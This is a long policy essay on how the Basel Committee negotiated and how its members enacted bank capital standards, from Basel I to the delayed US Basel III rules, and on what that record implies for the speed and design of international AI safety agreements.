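American banks had less to lose from a high floor. US law already required them to meet their minimum ratios under the standardised calculation as well, so a strong international floor would bring foreign competitors closer to the same terms. Members had impact figures for several possible floors by October 2016 but did not publish an agreed number until December 2017. More data could have made those figures more precise, but could not have settled how banks should share the costs. Staff of the Committee's secretariat told the GAO that the floor negotiations delayed the 2017 reforms by a year.

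The last three years of work on market risk are harder to classify. The Committee learned that some measures did not work well and replaced them. It also made the new pass marks easier than it had first proposed, and the GAO's public account does not explain why. Bankers supplied much of the technical evidence and also stood to gain from weaker requirements, so they could use the same letter to inform the Committee and to lobby it.

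Waiting for more information is also less useful when the subject changes quickly. The results of Basel II's third impact study were still useful when the Committee met in Madrid, a year after the study began. If negotiators spent a year on a similar study of AI, companies would already have replaced the models tested by the time the negotiators discussed the results.

### Whether the process is too closed

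Bankers complain about the results of the process and about its secrecy. Carney and Benton (2023), in *Basel reforms reveal shortcomings of international standard-setting process*, called the process "murky" on behalf of the American Bankers Association. They argued that the Committee asks for comments only after a proposal has taken shape, and that American regulators have already committed themselves to their own version by the time they consult on it. They also considered the final reforms out of date, noting that the package, in development for over a decade, did not address liquidity or interest-rate risk, the main causes of the American bank failures of 2023.

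The Committee has long presented its consultations as a strength. When the G10 governors endorsed Basel II, they praised the transparency and scale of the public consultations (Bank for International Settlements, *G10 central bank governors and heads of supervision endorse the publication*, 2004). Comments changed the later reforms, including the treatment of credit ratings and the standardised method for market risk. Large banks also had more direct access. The Federal Reserve arranged five meetings with the biggest American banks between February 2015 and June 2016, partly to hear their views and encourage them to comment.

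The GAO found that the American agencies had identified why reform was needed, considered alternatives and weighed costs and benefits, as guidelines for US regulators recommend, and that they had generally worked together well. Those findings cover only the American members. The GAO could not see the Committee's confidential papers, and it left the American negotiating positions out of its public report because the agencies considered them sensitive. Outsiders therefore still cannot tell which countries held up the output floor or what they received for giving way, which is consistent with the bankers' complaint that the process is opaque.

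Carney and Benton want American regulators to publish the aims of any new standard and take comments before international negotiations begin. People could then object before members had made concessions to one another. This would also add months to a process that Carney and Benton already criticise for producing outdated rules. Early comments might save some of that time later by exposing problems, such as the burden of the 2013 market-risk method, before specialists drafted the rules.

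## Does a larger membership slow agreement?

The Basel Committee's history gives only weak support to the idea that having fewer members would shorten the agreement stage. In theory it would, because any of the Committee's 28 jurisdictions can hold up a text by sustaining an objection.

### Decision costs and vetoes

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the standard account in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they weigh two costs against each other. Decision costs are the time and effort members spend reaching agreement, and they rise with the number who must consent. External costs are the losses a member expects from decisions others make against its interests. These fall as more members must consent, and they vanish under unanimity, because any member can then block a decision that would harm it. The best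 rule for a given subject is the one with the lowest total cost.

The time and effort needed to reach a decision rise most steeply near unanimity. If a proposal needs 20 of 28 members and one asks too much for its support, the others can seek another member's support instead. If it needs all 28, each member can try to claim the whole benefit of the deal in return for its consent. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock give the example of towns where 20% of the nearby property owners can block an exception to the zoning rules. Winning over 80% of owners is much easier than winning over all of them, because a stubborn owner who turns down compensation may find too few allies and end up with nothing. Buchanan and Tullock also expect decisions to take more time and effort in mixed groups, whose members know less about each other and bargain harder.

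Suppose that each member independently accepts a draft with probability 0.95. The chance that all n members accept is then 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% for 13 members (the number of countries on the Committee when it published Basel II) and 24% for 28. If every revised draft faces the same odds, 13 members need about two versions on average and 28 need just over four. With one meeting a quarter, the larger group takes nearly seven months longer on average.

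Disagreement matters as much as the number of members. If 13 members each accept with probability 0.90 instead of 0.95, all of them accept only 25% of the time. That small drop in willingness reduces the chance of unanimous acceptance about as much as adding 15 members would.

The political scientist Arild Underdal focused more on what members agree on than on how long they take. Under his "law of the least ambitious program", an agreement that needs everyone's consent goes no further than its least enthusiastic party will accept. If twelve countries want a 10% capital ratio and a thirteenth will accept no more than 8%, the result is 8%, and they may settle on it quickly. A large network can therefore stay fast by weakening its standards, which measuring only the time to agreement would not reveal.

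Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, identify exceptions to the law. Governments can pay a reluctant country to change its mind, and only countries whose participation is indispensable have a real veto. The law also fits new agreements better than revisions. Where an existing rule stays in force until members replace it, requiring consensus makes the rule hard to replace, whether it is strict or lax. A single government that liked an outdated AI standard could then keep it in force.

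### How two countries set the terms of Basel I

In practice, members' decisions depend on one another. Members trade concessions, work from drafts that a few of them have written, and feel pressure from countries whose markets their firms need. All three influences affected Basel I.

According to Herring's *International Coordination of Financial Supervision* (2017), the Committee struggled to agree on capital until Paul Volcker, chairman of the US Federal Reserve, met Robin Leigh-Pemberton, governor of the Bank of England. Their meeting led to a joint proposal, which the two countries' regulators published on 8 January 1987 after three months of talks. In Britain it appeared as the Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987). The proposal contained five risk weights from 0% to 100%, a method for counting guarantees and other off-balance-sheet commitments,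 and a common minimum ratio for all banks in both countries. The Bank said it hoped that Japan and the rest of the G10 would follow.

By 10 December 1987, 12 countries had developed a joint framework, which American regulators announced in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies will seek public comment on a proposed framework for risk-based capital* (1987). The final accord came seven months later, 18 months after the bilateral proposal. The British and Americans had drawn on two years of work inside the Committee for that proposal. They added a complete text and, in effect, a deadline, because they planned to introduce their own system as soon as possible after consulting on it.

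Scholars disagree about why other countries went along. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that the United States wanted to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones, and that other countries agreed only after it used its power in financial markets to remove the option of leaving the rules unchanged. According to an article from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, Congress wanted higher capital requirements, American banks objected that they were already struggling against Japanese competitors, and Congress responded by tying the increase to an international agreement. Herring considers the safety of the banking system the main motive and fair competition secondary.

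On either reading, the agreement between two large financial centres changed what the other ten members could expect if they refused. In the calculation above, it raised all ten probabilities of accepting at the same time. Two countries with small banking sectors could have agreed just as fast without changing any other member's position.

### The Committee before and after 2009

In 2009, after the G20 leaders called on the main financial standard-setters to review their membership, the Basel Committee more than doubled its number of member jurisdictions. *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance* describes the hope that the standards would look more legitimate, and that countries would apply them more consistently if the drafters had taken their circumstances into account.

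The agreement after Basel II involved more members but took less than half as long, which suggests that size was not the main cause of delay.

| Standard | Membership | Period counted | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I | Before enlargement | US–UK proposal (January 1987) to accord (July 1988) | 18 months |
| Basel II | Before enlargement | Decision to review Basel I (July 1998) to text (June 2004) | 71 months |
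| First Basel III package | Enlarged in 2009 | Lehman Brothers' failure (September 2008) to text (December 2010) | 27 months |
| Final Basel III reforms | After enlargement | Discussion paper (2013) to main text (December 2017) | More than 4 years |

The starting points are not strictly comparable, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that a larger membership slows agreement. The small Committee and the large one were each fast once and slow once. The last two rows are the most informative because the membership barely changed between them, but the urgency did. The 2008 crisis drove the first package and had faded by the time of the second.

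The subject of the negotiations also changed. In the first package, members mostly raised the amount and quality of capital that banks needed, and after the crisis few could argue that banks had enough. In the final reforms, members' interests conflicted in disputes such as the one over the output floor.

Members disagreed even over the first package. Money and Banking's *Global Finance Requires More Global Cooperation* recalls that in July 2010 some members insisted on higher capital requirements while others worried that these would make credit scarcer and more expensive. If the talks had failed, the stricter members could have threatened to restrict their own banks' dealings with banks from laxer countries. They never had to do so, but Oatley and Nabors see the same kind of market pressure behind Basel I.

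Doubling the membership may also have added few real vetoes. The same chapter on the Committee's governance attributes the content of Basel standards largely to the most influential members. If newcomers rarely insisted on changes, far fewer than 28 governments could stop a deal. Nobody knows whether the old Committee would have agreed on Basel III even faster.

Other parts of finance give somewhat more support to the idea that size matters. In 2017 the international body for securities regulators covered more than 115 jurisdictions and the one for insurance supervisors more than 200. Herring finds that both groups started cooperating later than banking supervisors and made less progress. But their members also had less in common. Securities regulators come from very different legal traditions, and the United States and the EU could not agree on whether insurers threaten financial stability.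 A small group is only one of five conditions that Herring lists as favouring cooperation. The others are shared objectives, agreement about what each policy would do, strong decision-making institutions, and influential experts who share a view of the problem.

### What slowed down internet standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) provides better evidence on divergent interests. It writes many of the standards the internet runs on, and its working groups are open to anyone. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) studied 2,601 IETF drafts from 1993 to 2003, when companies took over much of what had been a largely academic community.

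Groups with more commercial involvement might also be slow for other reasons, such as harder technology. Simcoe therefore compared standards with documents that only provide information or describe an experiment. Both kinds go through the same review, often in the same group. Standards tell firms how to build their products, so some firms gain and others lose, while companies have little reason to fight over the other documents. If commercial rivalry causes delay, it should slow standards much more.

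Simcoe measured commercial interest by the share of organisations on each group's mailing list with a .com or .net address, and nicknamed this share the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Each additional percentage point added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, compared with the other documents. Private-sector participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of about 234 days, or nearly eight months, for standards that took 774 days on average. Other versions of the analysis gave between 5.4 and 12.3 days per point, so the total delay could be from about five months to a year.

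The delay was greatest in areas close to commercial products, such as applications, and small or absent in the older routing technology underneath. Proposals from academic and non-profit authors also seemed to be delayed about five months longer in the main estimate, although this result was weaker in comparisons within a single working group. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to offer opponents, because a professor with one proposal, unlike a company, cannot give way on one standard in return for support on another.

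The first IETF meeting in 1986 had 21 participants, and by 2001 meetings regularly drew more than 2,000, as Simcoe reported in *Delay and de jure standardization* (2006). But in the mathematical model that accompanies the later study, adding members has no clear effect on delay. In a bigger group, each member has less chance of seeing its own proposal win and therefore less reason to hold out for it. Buchanan and Tullock's members, by contrast, hold out for compensation in return for their consent, so each additional veto makes agreement harder.

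Simcoe studied companies choosing technical formats, and governments may behave differently. Still, AI standards would have much in common with the slowest cases at the IETF, because the technology changes fast and the firms affected already have products to protect.

### Deciding without everyone's consent

A network can also weaken its members' vetoes without reducing its membership. The IETF works by "rough consensus", meaning the dominant view of a working group, supported by well over 51% of its active participants. The group's chair judges whether a rough consensus exists, without counting votes, and makes a last call for comments. A steering group then reviews the draft and invites comments from the whole IETF. Objectors can appeal, but one person cannot block a standard indefinitely.

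A draft is much more likely to pass if even a few objections can be ignored. In the earlier example, all 28 members accept a draft 24% of the time, but at least 26 accept it 84% of the time.

The IETF can overrule people because its standards largely don't need outside enforcement. A company that ignores one may find that its products no longer work with everyone else's. Bank capital rules lack this advantage, since a country that ignores them may help its banks compete. AI safety standards would mostly be like capital rules, because a developer that skips a required test still has a working model and has it sooner.

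Qualified-majority voting requires a fixed share of votes, above one half, to pass a decision, and sometimes gives larger members more votes. Hovi and Sprinz describe how European negotiations over exhaust standards for small cars stalled under unanimity in the late 1980s. Governments agreed on an ambitious standard after the rule changed to majority voting. Other factors also helped, and one case is not enough to estimate how much time voting usually saves. The outvoted governments also had to obey because EU law is binding, whereas an outvoted member of the Basel Committee could decline to enact the standard.

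Governments often decide by consensus even when the rules let them vote. In a database of international environmental agreements that Hovi and Sprinz cite, unanimity or consensus was the formal rule in 47% of cases but the actual practice in 79%. Under the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, members try to reach consensus on an amendment and, if that fails, can adopt it by a three-quarters majority. A holdout that knows it may lose a vote has more reason to compromise early.

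Another option is to let a neutral party break deadlocks, which Farrell and Simcoe (2011) examine in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*. They treat standard-setting as a war of attrition, in which the sponsors of better proposals hold out longer. Delay therefore helps the group pick a good standard, but the harm from waiting can outweigh the improvement. In some cases the group would do better to choose a proposal at random immediately.

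### Starting small with AI

Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning also suggests that a group should add countries as long as the harm from those left out outweighs the difficulty of bargaining with them. When the Basel Committee began, the banks of its dozen member countries did roughly 90% of international banking, according to Herring, so there was little to gain from adding more. Frontier AI development is also concentrated in a few countries, so an agreement among them could cover most of the leading companies.

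But the members of a small group may still disagree. Two rivals that each accept a draft with probability 0.5 both accept it 25% of the time, about as often as 28 members would all accept it with probability 0.95 each. The British and American regulators of 1987 already had similar approaches, since their joint system resembled both the one Britain used and the one American agencies had proposed a year earlier. The United States and China have no similar common starting point on AI.

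When a few countries agree, others may follow. More than 100 nations eventually adopted Basel I, according to the Cato Institute article. Securities regulators also started with a small group after Barings, a British bank, collapsed in early 1995 because of a trader's hidden losses in Singapore. That May, regulators from 16 countries with major futures and options markets met in Windsor and agreed on how to cooperate in emergencies. The much larger international body of securities regulators later adopted the same principles. Starting small also lets the first countries put rules in force while others are still deciding. But widening an agreement takes time. The US–UK proposal took 18 months to lead to Basel I, and at the current pace AI time horizons would double five times in that period, growing about 32-fold.

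The objections to a small membership concern legitimacy and coverage. Countries outside the Basel Committee received standards designed for richer economies, and many had reason to apply them half-heartedly. A small AI group would also lack the willing adoption that Open Philanthropy's case study attributed to slow consensus.

Gaps in coverage also attract the firms that most need oversight. For years before it collapsed in 1991, the Bank of Credit and Commerce International kept any single authority from supervising the whole group, even though some of the countries involved were founding members of the Committee. AI developers could likewise move their riskiest work to a country outside the agreement. Money and Banking suggests that countries with high standards restrict their firms' dealings with those in "regulatory havens". That would hurt a bank, which needs other banks to do business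 with, but it would do much less to limit an AI model that anyone can download.

One compromise is to let small groups work under a broad agreement. A Stanley Center brief on the Paris climate agreement supports this approach but warns that it works only with effective reviews of each country's actions. For AI, existing groups such as the network of AI safety institutes could fill that role if governments outside them were willing to have their own measures reviewed.

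Governments could also separate exchanging information from making rules. Herring notes that international cooperation against epidemics took nearly a century to develop, although every country wanted to stop them. Governments could not act together while they disagreed about which measures worked, so they began by sharing information on outbreaks and agreeing on how to classify diseases. A wide membership could likewise start by sharing reports of AI incidents while the few countries with frontier developers negotiated limits on the models. The other countries would have no say in those limits, but they would have some of the evidence needed to judge them.

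## What the 2008 financial crisis sped up, and what it did not

After Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the Basel Committee agreed on two packages of new bank rules within 27 months, even though its membership more than doubled in that time. Members could agree so quickly partly because they gave banks years to comply. The first Basel III package did not take full effect until January 2019, more than ten years after Lehman failed, so its total implementation lag was about as long as Basel I's.

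### From Lehman's failure to Basel III

| Date | Event | Months since Lehman's failure |
|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | G20 leaders set deadlines in Washington | 2 |
| January 2009 | Committee publishes drafts of an emergency package | 4 |
| April 2009 | G20 leaders create the FSB in London | 7 |
| July 2009 | Committee adopts the emergency package | 10 |
| July 2010 | GHOS agrees the overall design of Basel III | 22 |
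| September 2010 | GHOS sets the new capital ratios | 24 |
| November 2010 | G20 leaders endorse them in Seoul | 26 |
| December 2010 | Committee publishes the Basel III text | 27 |
| December 2011 | Revised deadline for the emergency trading-book rules | 39 |
| January 2013 | First Basel III minimum ratios begin | 52 |
| January 2019 | Main capital requirements take full effect | 124 |

The G20's *Declaration of the Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy* (2008) said that regulators in some advanced countries had failed to keep pace with financial innovation. It set a deadline of 31 March 2009 for the most urgent parts of its action plan, including stronger capital requirements for securitisation, in which banks bundle loans together and sell claims on the repayments.

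The leaders also wanted a stronger body to coordinate the work. In April 2009, they re-established the Financial Stability Forum, which dated from 1999, as the Financial Stability Board, with more members and a broader mandate (Financial Stability Board, 2009). The board began work at once and received its formal charter five months later at the leaders' Pittsburgh summit (Financial Stability Board, 2009).

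In January the Basel Committee (2009) published drafts of its emergency amendments to Basel II and gave banks eight weeks to comment on the main trading-book changes. The final version, which the Basel Committee (2009) announced on 13 July, raised risk weights for resecuritisations, which are bundles of debt made from pieces of other bundles. It also required banks to add a second calculation to their value-at-risk models, which estimate a loss that trading positions should rarely exceed. Because a model that relies on data from calm years gives a low estimate just before a crisis, the second calculation had to use data from 12 continuous months of severe stress.

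*Bank regulation and supervision* (Esho, Farag and Reynolds, 2025), a lecture by members of the Basel Committee's secretariat, calls the measures the Committee adopted in July 2009 "quick fixes" for obvious flaws. For Basel II, the Committee had finished an impact study before its last consultation, which added many months to the process. This time it published its study (Basel Committee, 2009) in October, three months after adopting the rules. The study found that average capital requirements for the trading book would increase by two to three times their existing level, excluding one class of complex positions.

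The Basel Committee took six months to get from draft to final rule, but then lost some of the time saved by postponing the start date. Its *Adjustments to the Basel II market risk framework* (2010) moved the start from the end of 2010 to the end of 2011, partly so that supervisors could review banks' models properly. It also eased one of the securitisation charges for two years.

### Why members agreed quickly

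Deadlines from national leaders made the top officials meet more often. GHOS agreed the design of Basel III on 26 July 2010 and set the ratios seven weeks later, on 12 September. During the next round of reforms it met once or twice a year, and at that pace a question left open in July could have waited until the following year. But in June 2010 the G20 finance ministers had asked for rules in time for the Seoul summit in November, and missing that date would have embarrassed the governors in front of their own governments.

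The leaders also published a progress report on each of the 47 actions they had agreed in Washington, alongside the G20's *Declaration on Strengthening the Financial System* (2009). In the Basel Committee's *Report to the G20 on response to the financial crisis* (2010), Nout Wellink, who chaired the Committee, called South Korea's leadership of the G20 critical to maintaining its momentum. He was speaking in Seoul as a guest of the Korean authorities, so some of this praise was courtesy.

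The crisis also discredited the existing rules, which the need for consensus would normally have protected. According to the Basel Committee, a wide range of people had lost faith in the risk-weighted ratios that banks reported by the peak of the crisis.

The leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets and ignores risk weights, shows the effect. GHOS agreed to test a minimum of 3%, using Tier 1 capital, which consists of common equity and a few similar instruments. A bank with €1,000 million of assets would need €30 million, however safe it believed those assets to be. If it calculated its risk-weighted assets at €300 million, the new 6% Tier 1 requirement would be €18 million, so the leverage ratio would be the stricter limit. But the 3% minimum was not planned to become binding until 2018, after any final adjustments in 2017.

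Much of the preparatory work had begun before Lehman failed. The Committee published its January 2009 drafts only nine weeks after the Washington summit, but the drafts followed up recommendations that the Financial Stability Forum had made in April 2008. The Committee had also issued new principles on liquidity, a bank's ability to pay what it owes on time, in the month Lehman failed. The Basel III text took 32 months counting from April 2008, compared with 27 counting from Lehman's failure. The crisis probably shortened the time between a draft and a decision more than it sped up the drafting.

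Finally, banks were in a poor position to object because many had needed public money. One result was the capital conservation buffer, which is extra common equity worth 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. A bank can draw on the buffer in bad times, but the closer its capital falls to the minimum ratio, the less it may pay out in dividends and bonuses. The Committee pointed out that some banks had kept making generous payments even as their capital deteriorated. Those payments were hard to defend in 2010, although the public record does not show how much harder banks would have fought the buffer in better times.

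The same weakness made it dangerous to apply strict rules at once. A bank short of capital can cut its lending, which deepens a recession. In January 2009 the Committee had therefore promised not to raise the global minimum ratios during a period of stress.

### The long phase-in

The Basel Committee's *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision announces higher global minimum capital* (2010) reports that the group raised the minimum for common equity, the highest-quality capital, from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets. A buffer of 2.5% brought the total to 7%. A bank with €800 million of risk-weighted assets would therefore need €56 million of common equity instead of €16 million, but it had until 2019 to reach that level.

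| From 1 January | Minimum common equity | Conservation buffer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3.5% | none | 3.5% |
| 2014 | 4% | none | 4% |
| 2015 | 4.5% | none | 4.5% |
| 2016 | 4.5% | 0.625% | 5.125% |
| 2017 | 4.5% | 1.25% | 5.75% |
| 2018 | 4.5% | 1.875% | 6.375% |
| 2019 | 4.5% | 2.5% | 7% |

Suppose the same bank had €40 million of common equity in late 2010, or 5% of its risk-weighted assets. It would have been €16 million short of the final 7% requirement. If regulators had demanded 7% immediately, the bank would have had to sell new shares in a weak market or cut its risk-weighted assets by 29%. With about eight years to comply, it could retain €2 million of profit a year and keep lending.

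The long timetable made it much easier for a country with weak banks to agree. Its government could accept the final number in 2010 without risking an immediate cut in lending, and countries that wanted stricter rules got a written commitment to 7%. The Committee's impact study had found that large banks would together need significant additional capital, so a shorter timetable would probably have meant a lower number or a longer negotiation. Countries could also move faster, and GHOS encouraged them to do so where appropriate.

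The dates in the table overstate the delay a little. Banks knew the final ratios from September 2010, and GHOS expected banks below 7% to hold back profits and build the buffer as soon as they reasonably could. Other parts took even longer; for example, banks could count some older types of capital, in shrinking amounts, for most of the decade from 2013.

Negotiators could also use a long phase-in to win agreement on AI, but there would be less reason for it. Banks needed time to build up capital from profits, whereas a developer does not have to save for years before running a safety test. A six-year phase-in would also cover 20 doublings of the time horizon at the current pace, if the trend lasted that long, and the test would be useless well before the phase-in ended.

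### What members weakened or postponed

The liquidity coverage ratio requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The 2010 timetable set it to apply from January 2015. In January 2013, GHOS widened the range of assets that counted, adjusted the assumed withdrawals and let banks start at 60% of the requirement, rising to 100% in 2019 (Basel Committee, *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision endorses revised liquidity standard*). A bank with assumed withdrawals of €100 million over 30 days therefore needed only €60 million of liquid assets in 2015.

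The Committee said that the new assumptions better reflected what had happened in past periods of stress. Mervyn King, who chaired GHOS, stressed that the rule would not hinder banks in financing a recovery. Caiger-Smith reported in *Banks cheer as Basel waters down LCR plans* that bank shares surged on the news. The revision may have corrected some mistakes in a rule that members had agreed in a hurry, but banks could also win concessions more easily by then, more than four years after Lehman's failure.

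GHOS also asked the Committee to spend another year on how the ratio should treat loans from central banks. American regulators were still working on a version of that question in October 2026. *Imminent US shake-up of LCR slated to include discount window* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that the regulators were about to bring the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility into the rule.

The hardest question, how far banks could rely on their own risk models, went to the second round of reforms.

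### Why the shocks of 2020 and 2023 had less effect

The Covid-19 pandemic lengthened the lag. On 27 March 2020, sixteen days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, GHOS postponed the final Basel III reforms by a year, to January 2023, and moved the end of the output floor's phase-in to 2028. According to the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision announce deferral of Basel III implementation* (2020), GHOS wanted banks and supervisors to concentrate on the emergency. It could act within weeks because it was only changing dates, and no member had to accept a stricter rule.

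The bank failures of 2023 looked more like those of 2008. Silicon Valley Bank and two other American regional banks failed, as did Credit Suisse, one of the world's most important banks. Together they had more than $1 trillion of assets. The Basel Committee published a report on the causes within seven months, but BIS said the report's discussion did not indicate any planned revision of the standards. The Committee gave priority to better supervision and left possible rule changes to "the medium term" (Basel Committee, 2023).

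The response on liquidity was slow. The Basel Committee (2024) sent the G20 a progress report on liquidity at the request of the Brazilian presidency. In March 2026 GHOS endorsed targeted reviews of two standards, but BIS reported that they concerned crypto-assets and the method for identifying the most important global banks. In May the Basel Committee (2026) was still considering whether to update its liquidity principles of September 2008. In November, 44 months after Silicon Valley Bank failed, it agreed to consult on targeted revisions, according to AiSeek's *Basel Committee Agrees to Targeted Consultation on Liquidity Principles* (2026). The principles are guidance for banks and supervisors, separate from the required ratios.

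One reason is that the American failures did little to discredit the Basel standards. *Lessons from the 2023 banking turmoil* (2026), from the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, notes that most of the failed banks were not subject to Basel III. Supervisors had noticed problems at these banks but had not acted early or forcefully enough. Other countries could reasonably conclude that the United States should apply the existing rules more widely and supervise its banks better.

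Credit Suisse consistently reported a net stable funding ratio (NSFR), Basel III's longer-term liquidity measure, above the required 100% before it failed. Withdrawals during the turmoil also far exceeded what both liquidity rules assumed. These were good reasons to change the rules. Alexander (2025), in *How to reform the NSFR… and why regulators may never get there*, described proposals such as recalibrating the ratio and limiting how much a bank relies on a few sources of money, but doubted in the headline that regulators would ever make such changes.

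The Committee was also still urging members to enact the final Basel III reforms as soon as possible, and reopening the standards might have given slower countries an excuse to wait. G20 leaders set no deadline for new liquidity rules either.

Severity alone does not explain which shocks lead to quick agreement. The Latin American debt crisis threatened some of the world's largest banks, but agreement on Basel I still took about six years. Esho and colleagues count at least 15 episodes of market stress since the 2008 crisis, most of which began outside the banking system, and none led to a new package on the scale of Basel III. The 2008 crisis differed because it hit many members at once and exposed weaknesses in rules they shared, so few could treat it as another country's mistake. Leaders then took charge when some of the proposals were already well developed.

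### Whether AI rules will have to wait for a disaster

If agreement requires a shock, governments may not accept strict international rules on AI until something goes badly wrong. The Basel case study that Open Philanthropy sponsored supports a milder version of this argument, in which many non-catastrophic warnings could have the same effect as one disaster.

The record since 2008 suggests that a serious warning may not be enough to change international rules. Governments contained the 2023 bank failures, which led mostly to reports and guidance. After a comparable AI incident, governments could blame one careless company or one country's regulator and leave the rules as they are.

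A disaster large enough to force agreement might be too damaging to learn from. Esho and colleagues cite an estimate that banking crises cost high-income countries a median of about 35% of a year's GDP over three years. But in 2008 governments could still rescue banks, and officials had the next two years to rewrite the rules. If people lost control of a highly capable AI system, or someone used one to cause mass deaths, there might be no similar chance to repair the damage and try again.

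It could also be hard to establish that AI was responsible. In 2008 banks' losses could be traced to particular assets, such as resecuritisations, and within ten months the Committee had raised their risk weights. Cyberattacks are harder to trace. The Committee said in May 2026 that malicious use of frontier AI could change the speed and scale of cyber incidents, and that it would continue to monitor developments. If hackers shut down payments at several banks, investigators would have to find out whether the hackers used an AI model, which one, and whether they could have succeeded without it. If the hackers ran a downloaded model on their own computers, no AI company would have a record of it. Governments that disagreed about the cause would probably also disagree about what rule to adopt.

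Even if a crisis offered a clear lesson, the standards that followed might come too late. The July 2009 package was the fastest set of binding requirements to come out of the financial crisis. It took ten months to agree and was due to be fully in force after 39 months. At the current pace, AI time horizons would double nearly three times in ten months and about 11 times in 39. The package also amended an existing accord, and because AI has no international accord, negotiators would first have to settle definitions, tests and membership, as they did for Basel I.

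Governments can do some of that work before a crisis. They could draft rules and try out tests now, even if they cannot yet agree on the limits, so that leaders have something to adopt when they want to act. They could also agree on what evidence would justify suspending a model's release. GHOS needed only weeks to postpone Basel III in 2020 because everyone already knew what it was postponing.

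## From international agreement to national law: the final Basel III reforms

The Basel Committee published the main part of the final Basel III reforms in December 2017, with a start date that GHOS later moved to January 2023. In early December 2026 the United States still had no final rule. By then, transposition had taken the American agencies nine years, roughly twice as long as the Committee took to negotiate the text. When the agencies published the first version of their rule, they said most of the affected banks already had enough capital to meet it. A shortage of capital therefore does not explain the delay, although it helps explain the long phase-in agreed in 2010.

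### The American rule from 2017 to 2026

The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) write American capital rules together. They issued their first proposal on 27 July 2023, more than five and a half years after the international agreement. According to the FDIC's *Agencies Request Comment on Proposed Rules to Strengthen Capital Requirements* (2023), the proposal would have applied to banks with at least $100 billion of assets and raised their total required common equity by 16%. Banks would have started the transition in July 2025 and finished it in July 2028.

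Part of that increase came from the agencies setting higher risk weights for mortgages and retail loans than the Basel standard did, so that the largest banks would not gain an advantage over smaller American ones. The regulators were also divided over the proposal, which the Federal Reserve's board approved by 4 votes to 2 and the FDIC's by 3 to 2 (regreport.info, *Banking agencies propose stricter capital requirements, seek comments by Nov. 30*, 2023).

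Banks and some members of Congress attacked the US proposal, according to Brookings' *The Basel III endgame* (2024). Some commenters said the mortgage weights would make it harder for first-time and lower-income buyers to get a loan. Pension funds objected that they could not qualify for the 65% risk weight, however safe they were, because it was limited to companies with listed securities. Others complained that the agencies had offered little economic analysis and had ignored the overlap with the Federal Reserve's stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a hypothetical recession and are used to set part of its capital requirement.

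In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced plans to ease the proposed rules. In *The Next Steps on Capital* (2024), he promised "broad and material changes" and a second round of comments. Banks with $100 billion to $250 billion of assets would be exempt from most of the new rules. Required common equity would rise by 9% for the eight American global systemically important banks, those whose failure would do the most damage. PwC's *Basel III endgame* (2024) put the increase under the original proposal at 19%.

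The agencies never published that version. Donald Trump won the presidential election eight weeks after the speech, and new leaders at the agencies started again. On 19 March 2026 they rescinded the 2023 proposals and issued three new ones, with comments due by 18 June. One contains the Basel III rules and is aimed at the nine largest and most international banking groups. Its market-risk rules also cover other banks with large trading businesses, and any other bank may opt in to the whole approach. Another lowers many risk weights for other banks. The third changes the capital surcharge on the eight systemically important banks.

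| Version | Banks in the estimate | Change in required common equity |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 proposal | All affected holding companies | +16% |
| September 2024 plan, including surcharge changes | Systemically important banks | +9% |
| March 2026 Basel III proposal alone | Nine largest groups | +1.4% |
| March 2026, including surcharge changes | Nine largest groups | −2.4% |
| March 2026, including surcharge and stress-test changes | Nine largest groups | −4.8% |

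The 2026 figures come from the agencies' analysis, reproduced in the law firm Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026). The fairest comparison with Barr's 9% is the −2.4% figure, because both include the surcharge. On that measure the requirement moved by more than 11 percentage points in 18 months, while the international standard stayed the same.

Other estimates differ. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) puts the increase under the 2023 proposal at 9%, compared with the agencies' estimate of 16%. For the 2026 Basel III proposal, it measures Tier 1 capital instead of common equity and reports a 1.6% increase for the largest banks. That becomes a 6% cut when it includes the changes to the surcharge and stress tests and the looser leverage ratio that the agencies finished in late 2025. Federal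 Reserve staff estimated that all the changes would reduce Tier 1 requirements across the banking system by about $117 billion.

The stress-test changes became final on 30 September 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026). On 1 December Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor as vice chair for supervision, told a House committee that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finish the rest (Bowman, 2026, *Testimony by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on supervision and regulation*). The FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, said at the same hearing that the three agencies aimed to do so before the end of the year. *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Federal Reserve's board would vote on 10 December. The FDIC and the OCC also have to adopt the joint rules.

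### Europe and Britain

The EU enacted most of the package before the United States did. Its law took effect in January 2025, seven years after the Basel agreement, although the output floor does not reach its full 72.5% until 2030. The law let the European Commission postpone the trading-book rules for up to two years, and the Commission did so in two steps, first to January 2026 and then to January 2027. Both times, its main reason was that American and British plans were uncertain and it did not want European banks to compete on worse terms.

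Britain postponed almost everything. The Prudential Regulation Authority, its bank supervisor, first proposed to start in January 2025.

| Rules | First planned start | Later start dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU, most of the package | January 2025 | None |
| EU, trading book | January 2025 | January 2026, then January 2027 |
| UK, most of the package | January 2025 | July 2025, then January 2026, then January 2027 |
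| UK, banks' own models for market risk | January 2025 | As above, then January 2028 (proposed in July 2025) |
| US | July 2025 | No date in the March 2026 proposal |

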